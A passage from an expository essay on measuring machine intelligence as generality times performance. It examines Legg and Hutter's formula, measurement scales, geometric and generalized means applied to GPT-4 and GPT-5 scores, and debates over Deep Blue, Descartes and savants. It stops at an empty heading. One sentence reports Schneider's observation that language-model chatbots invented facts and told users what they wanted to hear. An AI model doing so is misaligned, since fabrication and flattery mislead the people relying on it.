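- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra digit of program length.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on rewards.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

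Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Because simple environments get more weight, agents do better on average by expecting simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

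Each term in the formula is a weight multiplied by a performance, and the terms are added together. Legg and Hutter describe an agent's score, Υ, as "a weighted sum of its performance over the space of all environments". It has the same form as the average in the ten-task example, but with unequal weights. Υ is also the product of two factors, the total weight of the environments where the agent earns something and its weighted mean reward in those environments.

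A narrow system therefore gets some credit. Legg and Hutter say that the universal intelligence of Deep Blue, the chess computer, is "very low". It does very well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly all others. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

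Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the program picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would never play decent chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue would miss even trivial ones. Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking rather than measure it, because no computer can calculate K exactly. They are unsure where humans would rank. They think people would do well in extremely simple environments but can't easily say how people would do in complex ones, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do nearly as well.

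The limit on total reward has the same effect here as the ceiling in the ten-task example. If chess takes 1,000 binary digits to describe (an invented figure), then chess can add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, however well it plays. Legg and Hutter introduced the limit to keep the sum of rewards finite without choosing how much future rewards should count. But without one, a large enough reward for chess would outweigh everything else.

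Deep Blue's low score is due as much to the complexity of chess as to its own narrowness. An agent that specialised in one of the simplest environments could earn a substantial score, while one that mastered an enormous range of complex environments could earn almost nothing. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

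Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking also depends on the reference computer, but they expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the reference computer is itself simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that with an unusual reference computer, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as one acts as the chosen agent would, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then choose a reference computer on which this environment has a very large weight.

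In the ten-task example, the equivalent is giving chess more than 70% of the total weight, which puts the engine ahead of the person. Leike and Hutter call their reference computers unnatural, and one can fairly object that nobody would choose one. But they also report that attempts to define a "natural" reference computer have failed so far. So the formula ranks Deep Blue low only if the chosen weights make chess a small part of the total.

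Goertzel's general measure of intelligence is also a weighted sum. He defines intellectual breadth alongside it and does not multiply the two. He believes that no single number or list of numbers can capture intelligence in general.

### What kind of numbers one can multiply

Multiplying the two factors, unlike adding them, requires each to be measured on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the gaps between values are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means there is none of the quantity, so it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much as another. Training time and energy use have ratio scales. A capability score that a statistical model infers from right and wrong answers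 would have only an interval scale.

If performance has an arbitrary zero, the ranking by product is arbitrary too. Adding 1 to every performance score is a legitimate change on an interval scale, but it breaks the tie between the engine and the insect-like agent. The engine's product becomes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the agent's becomes 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, so the agent leads by more than five to one. Subtracting 0.05 from the original scores instead puts the engine ahead, 0.095 to 0.05.

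Adding 1 to all ten of each system's scores, including the engine's zeros, raises every ordinary average by 1 and leaves the order unchanged. The product does not rise by the same amount for every system, because the engine's performance excludes the nine tasks it cannot do. The product equals the average only if tasks that a system cannot do are scored 0.

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on scoring search engines, makes the same distinction. It permits ordinary means on an interval scale but reserves geometric means, which involve multiplication, for ratio scales. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) replies that this requirement is easy to meet. If a scoring rule gives 0 to a useless list of search results, its scores form a ratio scale, at least within that rule.

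The ten-task scores meet that standard. But squaring every score also gives 0 for useless work and 1 for perfect work, and it would cut the insect-like agent's product to 0.01 while leaving the engine's at 0.1. A clear zero is therefore not enough to establish whether the original or the squared scores measure performance. We would also need a reason to believe that a score of 0.2 represents twice as much performance as 0.1.

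Hernández-Orallo's test shows what such a reason might look like. The test asks language models to continue sequences, such as a list of countries that runs clockwise around the Mediterranean from Italy. The difficulty of an item, in bits, depends on how much information it takes to specify the pattern, given the terms already shown, and on how many steps it takes to work out the answer from the pattern. Each additional bit doubles the effort of searching for the solution. Hernández-Orallo found that difficulty correlated at −0.79 with twelve models' performance on the items, so the bits do seem to measure how hard the items are for the models.

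The product still depends on whether ability is measured in bits or in search steps. Both units are sensible, but they can give opposite rankings. Suppose a specialist has an ability of 20 bits and covers a tenth of all tasks, while a generalist has an ability of 10 bits and covers all of them. In bits, the specialist's product is 2 and the generalist's is 10. In search steps, 20 bits is about a million and 10 bits is about a thousand, so the specialist's product is about 100,000 and the generalist's is about 1,000.

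Generality needs a true zero too. The share of tasks covered has one, since 0 means that the system covers nothing. On the entropy scale, 0 bits means one task, and a system that can do nothing has no defined entropy, because computing its shares would mean dividing by zero. The entropy version matches the intuition by scoring a one-task system 0, but that score comes from where the scale puts its zero. Leike and Hutter note that no agent can score 0 on Legg and Hutter's Υ, because some environments reward every agent whatever it does, and that it is natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2.

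Multiplication has one advantage over addition, which is that the two factors do not need a common unit. To add generality and performance, one must decide how many points of skill a domain is worth. To multiply them, one can count domains for one and points for the other, and changing either unit multiplies every product by the same number. This only partly answers the doubt that Thorndike and colleagues had about weighing range against level, because the plain product assumes that doubling generality is worth as much as doubling performance. Anyone who thinks otherwise has to put exponents on the factors, and choosing the exponents again requires weighing range against level.

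The difference between multiplying and adding is also smaller than it looks. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(generality × performance) = log(generality) + log(performance)

So as long as both factors are above zero, ranking systems by the product gives the same order as ranking them by a sum on different scales. Perrier mentions additive conjoint measurement, which constructs scales for several attributes at once from their joint effects. In principle, researchers could ask people to rank many systems by intelligence and look for scales of generality and performance that reproduce the rankings. If they found some, they could describe people as either adding or multiplying the factors. Without independent scales for the two factors, systems with both factors above zero could not show which description was right. Only a system with a true zero on one factor and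 not on the other could, and no such system exists when generality is measured as the share of tasks covered.

### A separate minimum for each factor

The phrase "a sufficient amount of both" pointed to a separate minimum for each factor instead of a cut-off on the product:

Intelligent if generality ≥ g and performance ≥ p

If g and p are both set at 0.5, the person passes, but the engine fails because its generality is 0.1, and the insect-like agent fails because its performance is 0.1. The engine would still fail if its chess score rose to 10. An agent with perfect mastery of trivial tasks also fails, even if its generality is infinite, because its performance is too low. Zhou and colleagues use the same logic to explain failures on single tasks. In their example, a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 fails a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its second ability is too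 weak, and its surplus in the third does not help.

This reading also requires much less of the scores, which only have to rank systems on each factor. Squaring the scores or shifting their zero makes no difference, as long as we make the same change to the minimums.

When both factors have a ceiling of 1, a cut-off on the product also sets a minimum for each factor. If the product has to be at least 0.25, neither factor can be below 0.25, because the other cannot exceed 1 to make up for it. But a system that covers every task with a mean score of 0.3 has a product of 0.3, so it passes this cut-off even though it would fail a separate minimum of 0.5 for performance. Without a ceiling on performance, a high score can make up for very low generality. The engine that scores 10 has a higher product than the person, so it passes any cut-off that the person passes.

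Setting a minimum for each factor only sorts systems into intelligent and not intelligent. It doesn't rank a person above a chimpanzee if both pass. One can add a rule that a system is more intelligent than another if it is at least as good on both factors and better on one. That rule places the person above the insect-like agent, but it leaves the person and the engine unranked, because the person is more general and the engine performs better at what it does.

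A graded version would divide each factor by its minimum and take the smaller result. With minimums of 0.5, the engine and the insect-like agent both get 0.2, and the person gets 1.4. The engine stays at 0.2 whatever it scores on chess. This version still requires enough of both factors and lets us compare any two systems. But dividing by the minimums brings back the need for a true zero and makes the rankings depend on the minimums we choose. If the minimum for generality were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the engine that scores 10 would get 2 and overtake the person.

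## Scores that multiply across domains

The product definition multiplies two summary numbers, and if generality is the share of tasks covered, the result is an average. Another option is to multiply a system's scores in all the domains together directly. A single zero then makes the product zero, however high the other scores are.

Researchers who do this usually take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The root returns the result to the original scale, so in the earlier example with ten tasks, the person gets 0.7 and the insect-like agent gets 0.1. The chess engine gets 0, and would still get 0 if it scored 10 on chess. This fits the intuition about narrow systems better than the plain product did.

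*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that generate long videos, argues for the geometric mean by comparing a system that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on three requirements with one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. Using each system's lowest score would also penalize the 0.05, but then improvements on the other two requirements would not change the result. The geometric mean rises with any improvement, and a gain of a given size raises it most on the weakest requirement.

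### Ten domains and an ordinary average

*A Definition of AGI* takes an ordinary average over its ten Cattell–Horn–Carroll domains. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. These are close to generality and performance. The paper divides each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback.

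| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% or 58% |

GPT-5 has two published totals, apparently because its working memory gets 4 points in some places and 5 in others. The calculations below use 5.

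The table dates from 2025, and in August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for these two models. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report an estimate by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, Khoja says that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast.

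The zeros for long-term memory storage mean neither model can keep learning from new experiences after training. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that an average can hide such a zero, because a system could score 90% in total with 0% for memory storage and still be severely limited by a form of amnesia. It recommends publishing the scores for each domain alongside the total.

In its defence, the definition reserves the label "AGI" for a score of 100%, which no system can reach by making up for a weak domain with a strong one. Khoja's threshold of 95% is nearly as strict. Nine perfect domains give only 90%, so a system also needs at least half marks in its worst domain. Compensation matters only for lower scores, which people read as measures of progress.

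### Generalized means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to those intermediate scores. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that averages overstate how close current systems are. The alternative is a family of formulas called generalized means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and the exponent p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the limit as p approaches 0. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in two domains shows the effect of changing p.

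| p | Name | Result for 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 0.10 |

Fourati finds p = 1 too lenient and the negative values too harsh to use on their own, so the proposed measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. This is the area under the curve of Mₚ, divided by the width of the range:

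Area score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

By this measure, GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Their geometric means are 16% and 0%. The imaginary system with full marks in nine domains and no memory storage would have an area score of about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

Fourati argues that the area score is more realistic by comparing it with results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These results are closer to the area scores of 24% and 7% than to 58% and 27%. But a model's percentage on a test depends on how hard the designers made it. Fourati also lists results for GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, 50.8% on a test of factual accuracy and 94% on a mathematics competition. Because results vary this much between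 tests, one can find a test to match almost any overall score.

### The floor under a zero

GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean 0. It gets 16% because Fourati raises every score below 10⁻⁶ (one millionth of full marks) to that value. Fourati describes this floor as a way to keep the calculation stable and as a minimum level of detectable competence.

The calculation is easy to repeat with other floors. As fractions of full marks, GPT-5's other nine scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.00907. With a floor of ε, the geometric mean is therefore:

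(0.00907 × ε)^(1/10) ≈ 0.625 × ε^(1/10)

With a floor of 10⁻⁶, whose tenth root is about 0.25, GPT-5 scores 16%. With a floor of 10⁻³, whose tenth root is about 0.50, it scores 31%. So making the floor a thousand times higher doubles GPT-5's score, although GPT-5 still can't store anything.

| Floor | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area score | GPT-4, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 23% | 0.01% |
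| 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻³ | 31% | 29% | 4% |
| 10⁻² | 39% | 36% | 9% |

The floor also affects how much GPT-5 appears to improve on GPT-4. GPT-4 has four zeros, so it gains more from a higher floor. GPT-5's geometric mean is nearly 70 times GPT-4's with a floor of 10⁻⁶, but about four times with a floor of 10⁻².

The result also depends on the units. Fourati writes the formula for scores from 0 to 100, but GPT-5's published 16% only comes out if the scores run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, a floor of 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times smaller relative to the maximum score, and GPT-5 gets about 10%.

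There is no standard floor. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organisations on how efficiently they use AI, uses 10⁻⁹. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses 10⁻⁶ in a geometric mean of three measures of how stable an AI system's abilities are. Reynolds includes a floor because a test may record a zero by chance when the true value is slightly positive, and one such error should not reduce the whole score to zero. Reynolds adds that if a component really is zero, the result will still be close to zero. That holds for three components, because the cube root of 10⁻⁶ is 0.01. With ten domains, however, a system that scores zero in one domain would still get a quarter of the score it would have got with full marks in that domain.

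If the floor stands for the smallest ability a test can detect, 10⁻⁶ is much too low for these data. *A Definition of AGI* awards whole points out of ten in each domain, so it can't distinguish a system with one millionth of human memory storage from one with a hundredth. A floor of 10⁻² would be easier to defend and would more than double GPT-5's geometric mean.

The area score is less sensitive to the floor. For GPT-5 it stays at about 22% or above however small the floor is, because the positive values of p don't require one. It still rises by half, from 24% to 36%, when the floor goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻².

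### Splitting the domains

Any measure of generality depends somewhat on how the tasks are divided, but scores that multiply across domains are especially sensitive to the division. In an appendix, Fourati also uses geometric means to combine the narrower abilities within each of the ten domains, keeping their original weights. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it got no credit for adapting to feedback, which is worth only one of the ten points. Auditory processing falls from 60% to 1.4%, and visual processing from 40% to 1.1%. Speed, where GPT-5 got full marks on three of ten abilities and nothing on the rest, falls from 30% to about 0.01%.

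Combining all ten of these lower scores by another geometric mean gives GPT-5 about 1%, compared with 16% before. The ordinary average stays at 58%.

Fourati concludes that the original domain scores are inflated, so 24% should count as an upper limit. But the method gives no reason to stop at this level. Each ability covers many kinds of question, which could also be split, down to single questions. One wrong answer would then make the geometric mean 0, and almost everyone who takes a long test would score 0. To avoid this, someone has to choose a level below which to average scores and above which to multiply them. The low scores are partly a result of that choice, which would lower a person's score in the same way.

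The method works more smoothly when no score is zero. Fourati also applies it to 17 public benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets an area score of 67%, well ahead of three other models from 2025. One can calculate from the same results that GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58% to 56%, but a lower geometric mean, 40% to 42%. The order changes, even without a floor, because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Whether this weakness should outweigh GPT-5.1's lead elsewhere depends on how often poor screen-reading would stop a model from doing its work.

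### Bottlenecks

The main argument for multiplying scores is that a mind works like a machine with connected parts, so its weakest part limits the whole. *A Definition of AGI* compares intelligence to an engine, which loses horsepower if one component is defective, however good the others are. Khoja and Hiscott write that the full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". But the definition's total score is an ordinary average, which doesn't fit this view well. Fourati takes the engine comparison more literally and adds that human abilities depend on each other, citing research in which limits on working memory or processing speed hold back reasoning.

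The argument is often right for a single task. Suppose a task requires reading a chart and then doing a calculation, and a system reads the chart correctly 40% of the time and always calculates correctly. It completes the task 40% of the time (0.4 × 1), and better arithmetic won't help.

However, most tasks don't need every ability. Proving a theorem in one sitting takes reasoning and mathematics, but no hearing and little long-term memory storage. Suppose that 40% of the tasks people care about require remembering things from earlier weeks, and that a system without any such memory is perfect at everything else. It can do 60% of the tasks. Its ordinary average over the ten domains is 90%, which is too high, and its geometric mean is 0, or 25% with Fourati's floor, which is too low. An average over whole tasks gives the correct 60% without multiplying domain scores, because the tasks that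 the system fails already reflect its missing memory.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten mental faculties and say that a system with a significant weakness in any of them probably can't do some real-world tasks that most people can. This is consistent with multiplying scores across domains, but it doesn't justify a score near zero, because it concerns only some tasks. They propose reporting how a system compares with a sample of adults on each faculty.

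Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because in any weighted average a complete failure in one domain lowers the total by no more than that domain's weight. Reynolds criticises the equal weights in *A Definition of AGI* because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests weights based mostly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. But these weights give memory storage only 7%, down from 10%, so GPT-5's total would rise from 58% to about 65%.

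The evidence from human psychology may not carry over to AI. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that were good at one test tended to be good at the others, but the study did not find an interpretable set of separate abilities underlying the scores. So the ten human domains are a reasonable checklist of what to test, but an AI system may not have ten corresponding parts, each able to limit the others.

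### Workarounds

A system can sometimes use a strength to compensate for a weakness. A language model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create a false impression of generality. Rereading the record is slow and takes a lot of computation, and it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Looking up documents doesn't give the model a memory of its own experiences.

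These are good reasons to think a workaround is worse than the real ability, but not to think it is worthless. It is also hard to say which workarounds should count. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step uses its strength in writing to help it reason, and *A Definition of AGI* doesn't list this as a contortion.

Reynolds proposes a test to distinguish aids that extend an ability from aids that replace a missing one. Evaluators run the system with all its aids, then with damaged aids, then with none. In an invented example, two systems start at 80% on a test of retrieving information. One falls to 70% with damaged aids and 65% with none, so the aids were extending a real ability. The other falls to 45% and then 20%, so Reynolds would say that its original score mostly measured the aids. The test is a sensible way to learn how a system will cope when its tools fail, but it might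 be too strict as a test of intelligence, since a good mathematician could also do much worse on hard problems without anything to write on.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that the human brain has specialised modules too. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

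This disagreement matters little for an ordinary average but a lot for a geometric mean. Suppose we credit GPT-5's workarounds with 30% for memory storage instead of 0, the same change Fourati uses to imagine a future GPT-6. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. More than half of that rise comes from the first percentage point of memory. The geometric mean is therefore hard to interpret until we settle what counts as a workaround.

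Strict multiplication also gives the wrong answer for some people. Someone who is completely blind would score 0 for visual processing, and so 0 overall, even with full marks in the other nine domains. One could reply that sight isn't essential to intelligence and take it off the list, but then the result depends on a judgement about which abilities are essential. Reynolds similarly argues that, in practical decisions, whether a strength may offset a weakness depends on what the score is for. For example, a legal assistant's skill at arithmetic doesn't make up for its inventing a citation.

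A score of 0 seems much easier to justify for a chess engine than for GPT-5 or a blind person. Those two can use reading, hearing or touch to do part of what a missing ability would do, but an engine can't use its chess to recognise a face or hold a conversation.

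## Arguments over whether narrow systems are intelligent

Giving a chess engine a score of zero, or close to it, assumes that narrowness counts against intelligence. The usual argument for this is short:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to deal with many different kinds of problem.
2. A chess program deals with only one kind.
3. So a chess program is not intelligent.

Just after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the machine could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game afterwards. He thought that "the essence of intelligence would seem to be breadth", so he found it hard to credit Deep Blue with much intelligence.

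Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every way of counting domains is arbitrary, but even they accept that chess machines are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric". They write that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not submit a valid move, and that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. One could argue that chess is more than one kind of problem, since Deep Blue had to choose moves in positions that nobody had seen before, but the main dispute is over whether intelligence requires breadth.

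### Descartes and the universal instrument

The idea that intelligence requires generality is much older than computers. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagines machines that look and act like people, and gives two tests for telling them apart from real people. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touches it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others.

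Descartes attributes these failures to how machines work. He calls reason "an universal instrument" that people can use on every occasion, while the parts of a machine need an arrangement for each particular action. To cope with everything in life, a machine would need an enormous number of arrangements. He considers it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain them all, which at the time meant impossible for practical purposes.

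He applied the same reasoning to animals. Many animals are better than people at some things but show no skill at others. He argued that if their skill came from reason, they would have more reason than people and would surpass us at everything. He concluded that animals lack reason, and that nature acts in them as wheels and weights act in a clock, which measures time more exactly than a person can.

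Descartes's argument differs slightly from the modern three-step one. He treats narrowness as evidence. A machine's failures show that it acts from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge, and for him that is why it lacks reason. In the three-step argument, narrowness itself disqualifies the machine. The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about a chess program, but they would lead to different conclusions about a machine that covered everything through a huge collection of special arrangements.

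The argument about animals also assumes that reason, in anyone who has it, works about equally well on everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to doubt this. People can't detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, but it would be as unfair for a dolphin to blame us for this as it would be for us to call a self-driving car stupid because it can't play chess. A creature can fail at a task without lacking reason, since it may have the wrong senses or may never have encountered the task before.

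### Whether intelligence comes in degrees

One objection is that a system could have a little intelligence without having much. McDermott agrees that Deep Blue is "not actually intelligent", but later in the same article he suggests calling it a "little bit" intelligent, because it knows a great deal about a very narrow area. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. On their account, even the simplest thing with this capacity will succeed in some environments, and no finite thing will succeed in all of them, so they see no sharp break between narrow and general systems.

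If they are right, the argument from narrowness shows only that a chess program isn't very intelligent. But people often don't apply an adjective to something that has only a little of the quality. Someone who is 150 centimetres tall has some height, yet few would call them tall. Deep Blue could similarly have a little intelligence without being what people mean by "intelligent", and McDermott's two remarks would then be consistent. The product definition gives the same result if one adds a cut-off, since Deep Blue's score is low but above zero.

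But a scale of this kind starts very low. A thermostat uses a room's temperature to keep the room warm, so it seems to have a little intelligence too. One could reply that a thermostat has no goals of its own, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the goals of AI systems also come from their makers. Calling Deep Blue a little intelligent then doesn't credit it with much.

Some of the disagreement may arise because "intelligent" has two senses. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) distinguishes the comparative sense, in which one person is more intelligent than another, from a sense that means something like having thought or reason at all. The product definition gives amounts, so it suits the comparative sense. Someone who says that a calculator isn't intelligent probably means that it doesn't think. A low score on generality or performance doesn't express this,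 because a calculator has some of both and the definition therefore gives it some intelligence.

### Whether critics keep moving the standard

Another objection is that people demand breadth only after a machine has met their earlier standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Bostrom's observation that people regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. They also quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

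The history doesn't fit this very well. Descartes required breadth three centuries before the first electronic computer, and his example of a narrow machine that outdoes people was a clock. People also doubted that chess was a good test of intelligence before a machine had beaten a world champion in a match. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, and The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported that many cognitive scientists and philosophers were asking what intelligence is, rather than which player had more of it, though the machine had come close enough to winning to make them think about the question.

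According to Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the contrast between "narrow" and "general" arose when specialists began to use the term "AI" for programs that did a single task, such as reading handwriting or playing chess. To a layperson, calling such programs artificially intelligent made little sense.

People can also stop treating chess as a sign of intelligence without changing what they mean by intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play as well as strong human players without having broad abilities. It was reasonable to expect otherwise, because every strong human player can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn new games. Anyone who changed their mind about chess after Deep Blue had corrected a false belief about what chess requires.

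The objection works better against critics who keep changing the task, from chess to Go and then to something else. It could also apply to critics who demand breadth, if they ask for a few more domains each time a system covers the previous ones, but they can avoid it by saying in advance how much breadth would be enough. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, considers AI chatbots "clearly domain general" because they combine material from different subjects and from text, images and speech. If she is right, someone who dismissed Deep Blue as narrow needs a different reason to dismiss chatbots.

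### People with one outstanding ability

Savant syndrome seems to be a way to test the argument in humans. In *Savant Syndrome*, Treffert (2013) describes it as a rare condition in which people with a developmental disability or brain disorder have "islands of genius" that contrast with their overall limitations. The ability is usually in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). Most people with the condition have a measured IQ between 50 and 70, well below the average of 100, though a few score 125 or more.

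At 14, Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist with a mental disability, played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto without a mistake after hearing it once in a television film. Psychologists disagree about whether to call Lemke intelligent, only his musical ability intelligent, or neither.

Nettelbeck and Young (1996), in *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, conclude that "savant skills are not intelligent". They attribute the skills to a sound but narrowly focused long-term memory and an aptitude for one thing. They criticise the psychologist Howard Gardner, who believes that people have several separate intelligences, for overemphasising savants and ignoring the evidence for a general factor that different mental abilities share.

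Treffert takes nearly the opposite view, that savants are "astoundingly 'intelligent'" within their island of genius. He argues that IQ tests measure only one form of intelligence and rely heavily on language, which many autistic people find difficult. He once thought savants were not very creative, but changed his mind after watching many of them progress over the years from copying to improvising and then composing. In a 1987 study he cites, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six children with musical training. The study was very small, but it counts against the idea that savants can only reproduce what they have heard.

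Both sides accept that savants' abilities are narrow, and much of the disagreement is about how they work. *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009) describes savants as having exceptional recall of meaningless detail, or "memory without understanding". *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (2021) instead reports that calendar calculators grasp the rules behind calendars after seeing only a limited number of them, without using an explicit procedure. They can work in both directions, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the day of the week for 31 July 1914. Someone who had only memorised a list of dates would have to search through it to find those years, and would know nothing about dates that weren't on it.

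Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, list several names for these abilities, including "splinter skills", "islets of abilities" and "cognitive disharmony". They attribute the variety to different assumptions about how talent relates to intelligence.

Savants are a poor analogy for chess engines, however, because they are far more general than Deep Blue by any reasonable count of domains. Someone with an IQ of 60 scores low compared with other people but can usually talk, recognise friends, find their way around and learn new things. Nobody doubts that savants think, so the psychologists must be arguing about intelligence in the comparative sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that many autistic people object to the word "savant", and cite a proposal to treat such skills as part of normal human variation.

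Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, rather than for chess programs. The models she discusses could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invented facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Like human savants, they had wide abilities, with great strengths and marked weaknesses. She describes systems that excel at chess and Go as having a "highly specific, calculator-like kind of intelligence", so she still credits them with a kind of intelligence.

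### The way a program works

Perhaps people object to calling Deep Blue intelligent because of how it works. Many commentators in 1997 said it had no intelligence because it didn't understand chess positions and only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. A passage quoted in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a mailing-list exchange, ranks it below the stupidest person in intelligence because "It doesn't think, it reacts." People may also withdraw the word "intelligent" from almost anything once they can follow its workings step by step, which would help explain why the standard for intelligence seems to move.

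McDermott agreed with these commentators that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but he thought their argument was bad, because any successful explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that aren't intelligent. A single neuron shows no intelligence either. He asked people who insisted that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

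McDermott suspected that grandmasters work differently from Deep Blue. Suppose that most of their skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. We call this insight because the right position simply occurs to them. If a computer made the same comparison, we could watch it laboriously check the 10,000 positions, and it would seem to have no more insight than Deep Blue.

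McDermott compares people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that aeroplanes fly, on the grounds that their wings don't flap. A contributor to the mailing list made a similar comparison with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The analogy is a good reply to objections about Deep Blue's methods, but not to the charge that Deep Blue is narrow, which McDermott accepted. An aeroplane that could fly only between two cities would still fly, because flying doesn't require a range of destinations, but people disagree about whether thinking requires a range of subjects.

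### Block's lookup machine

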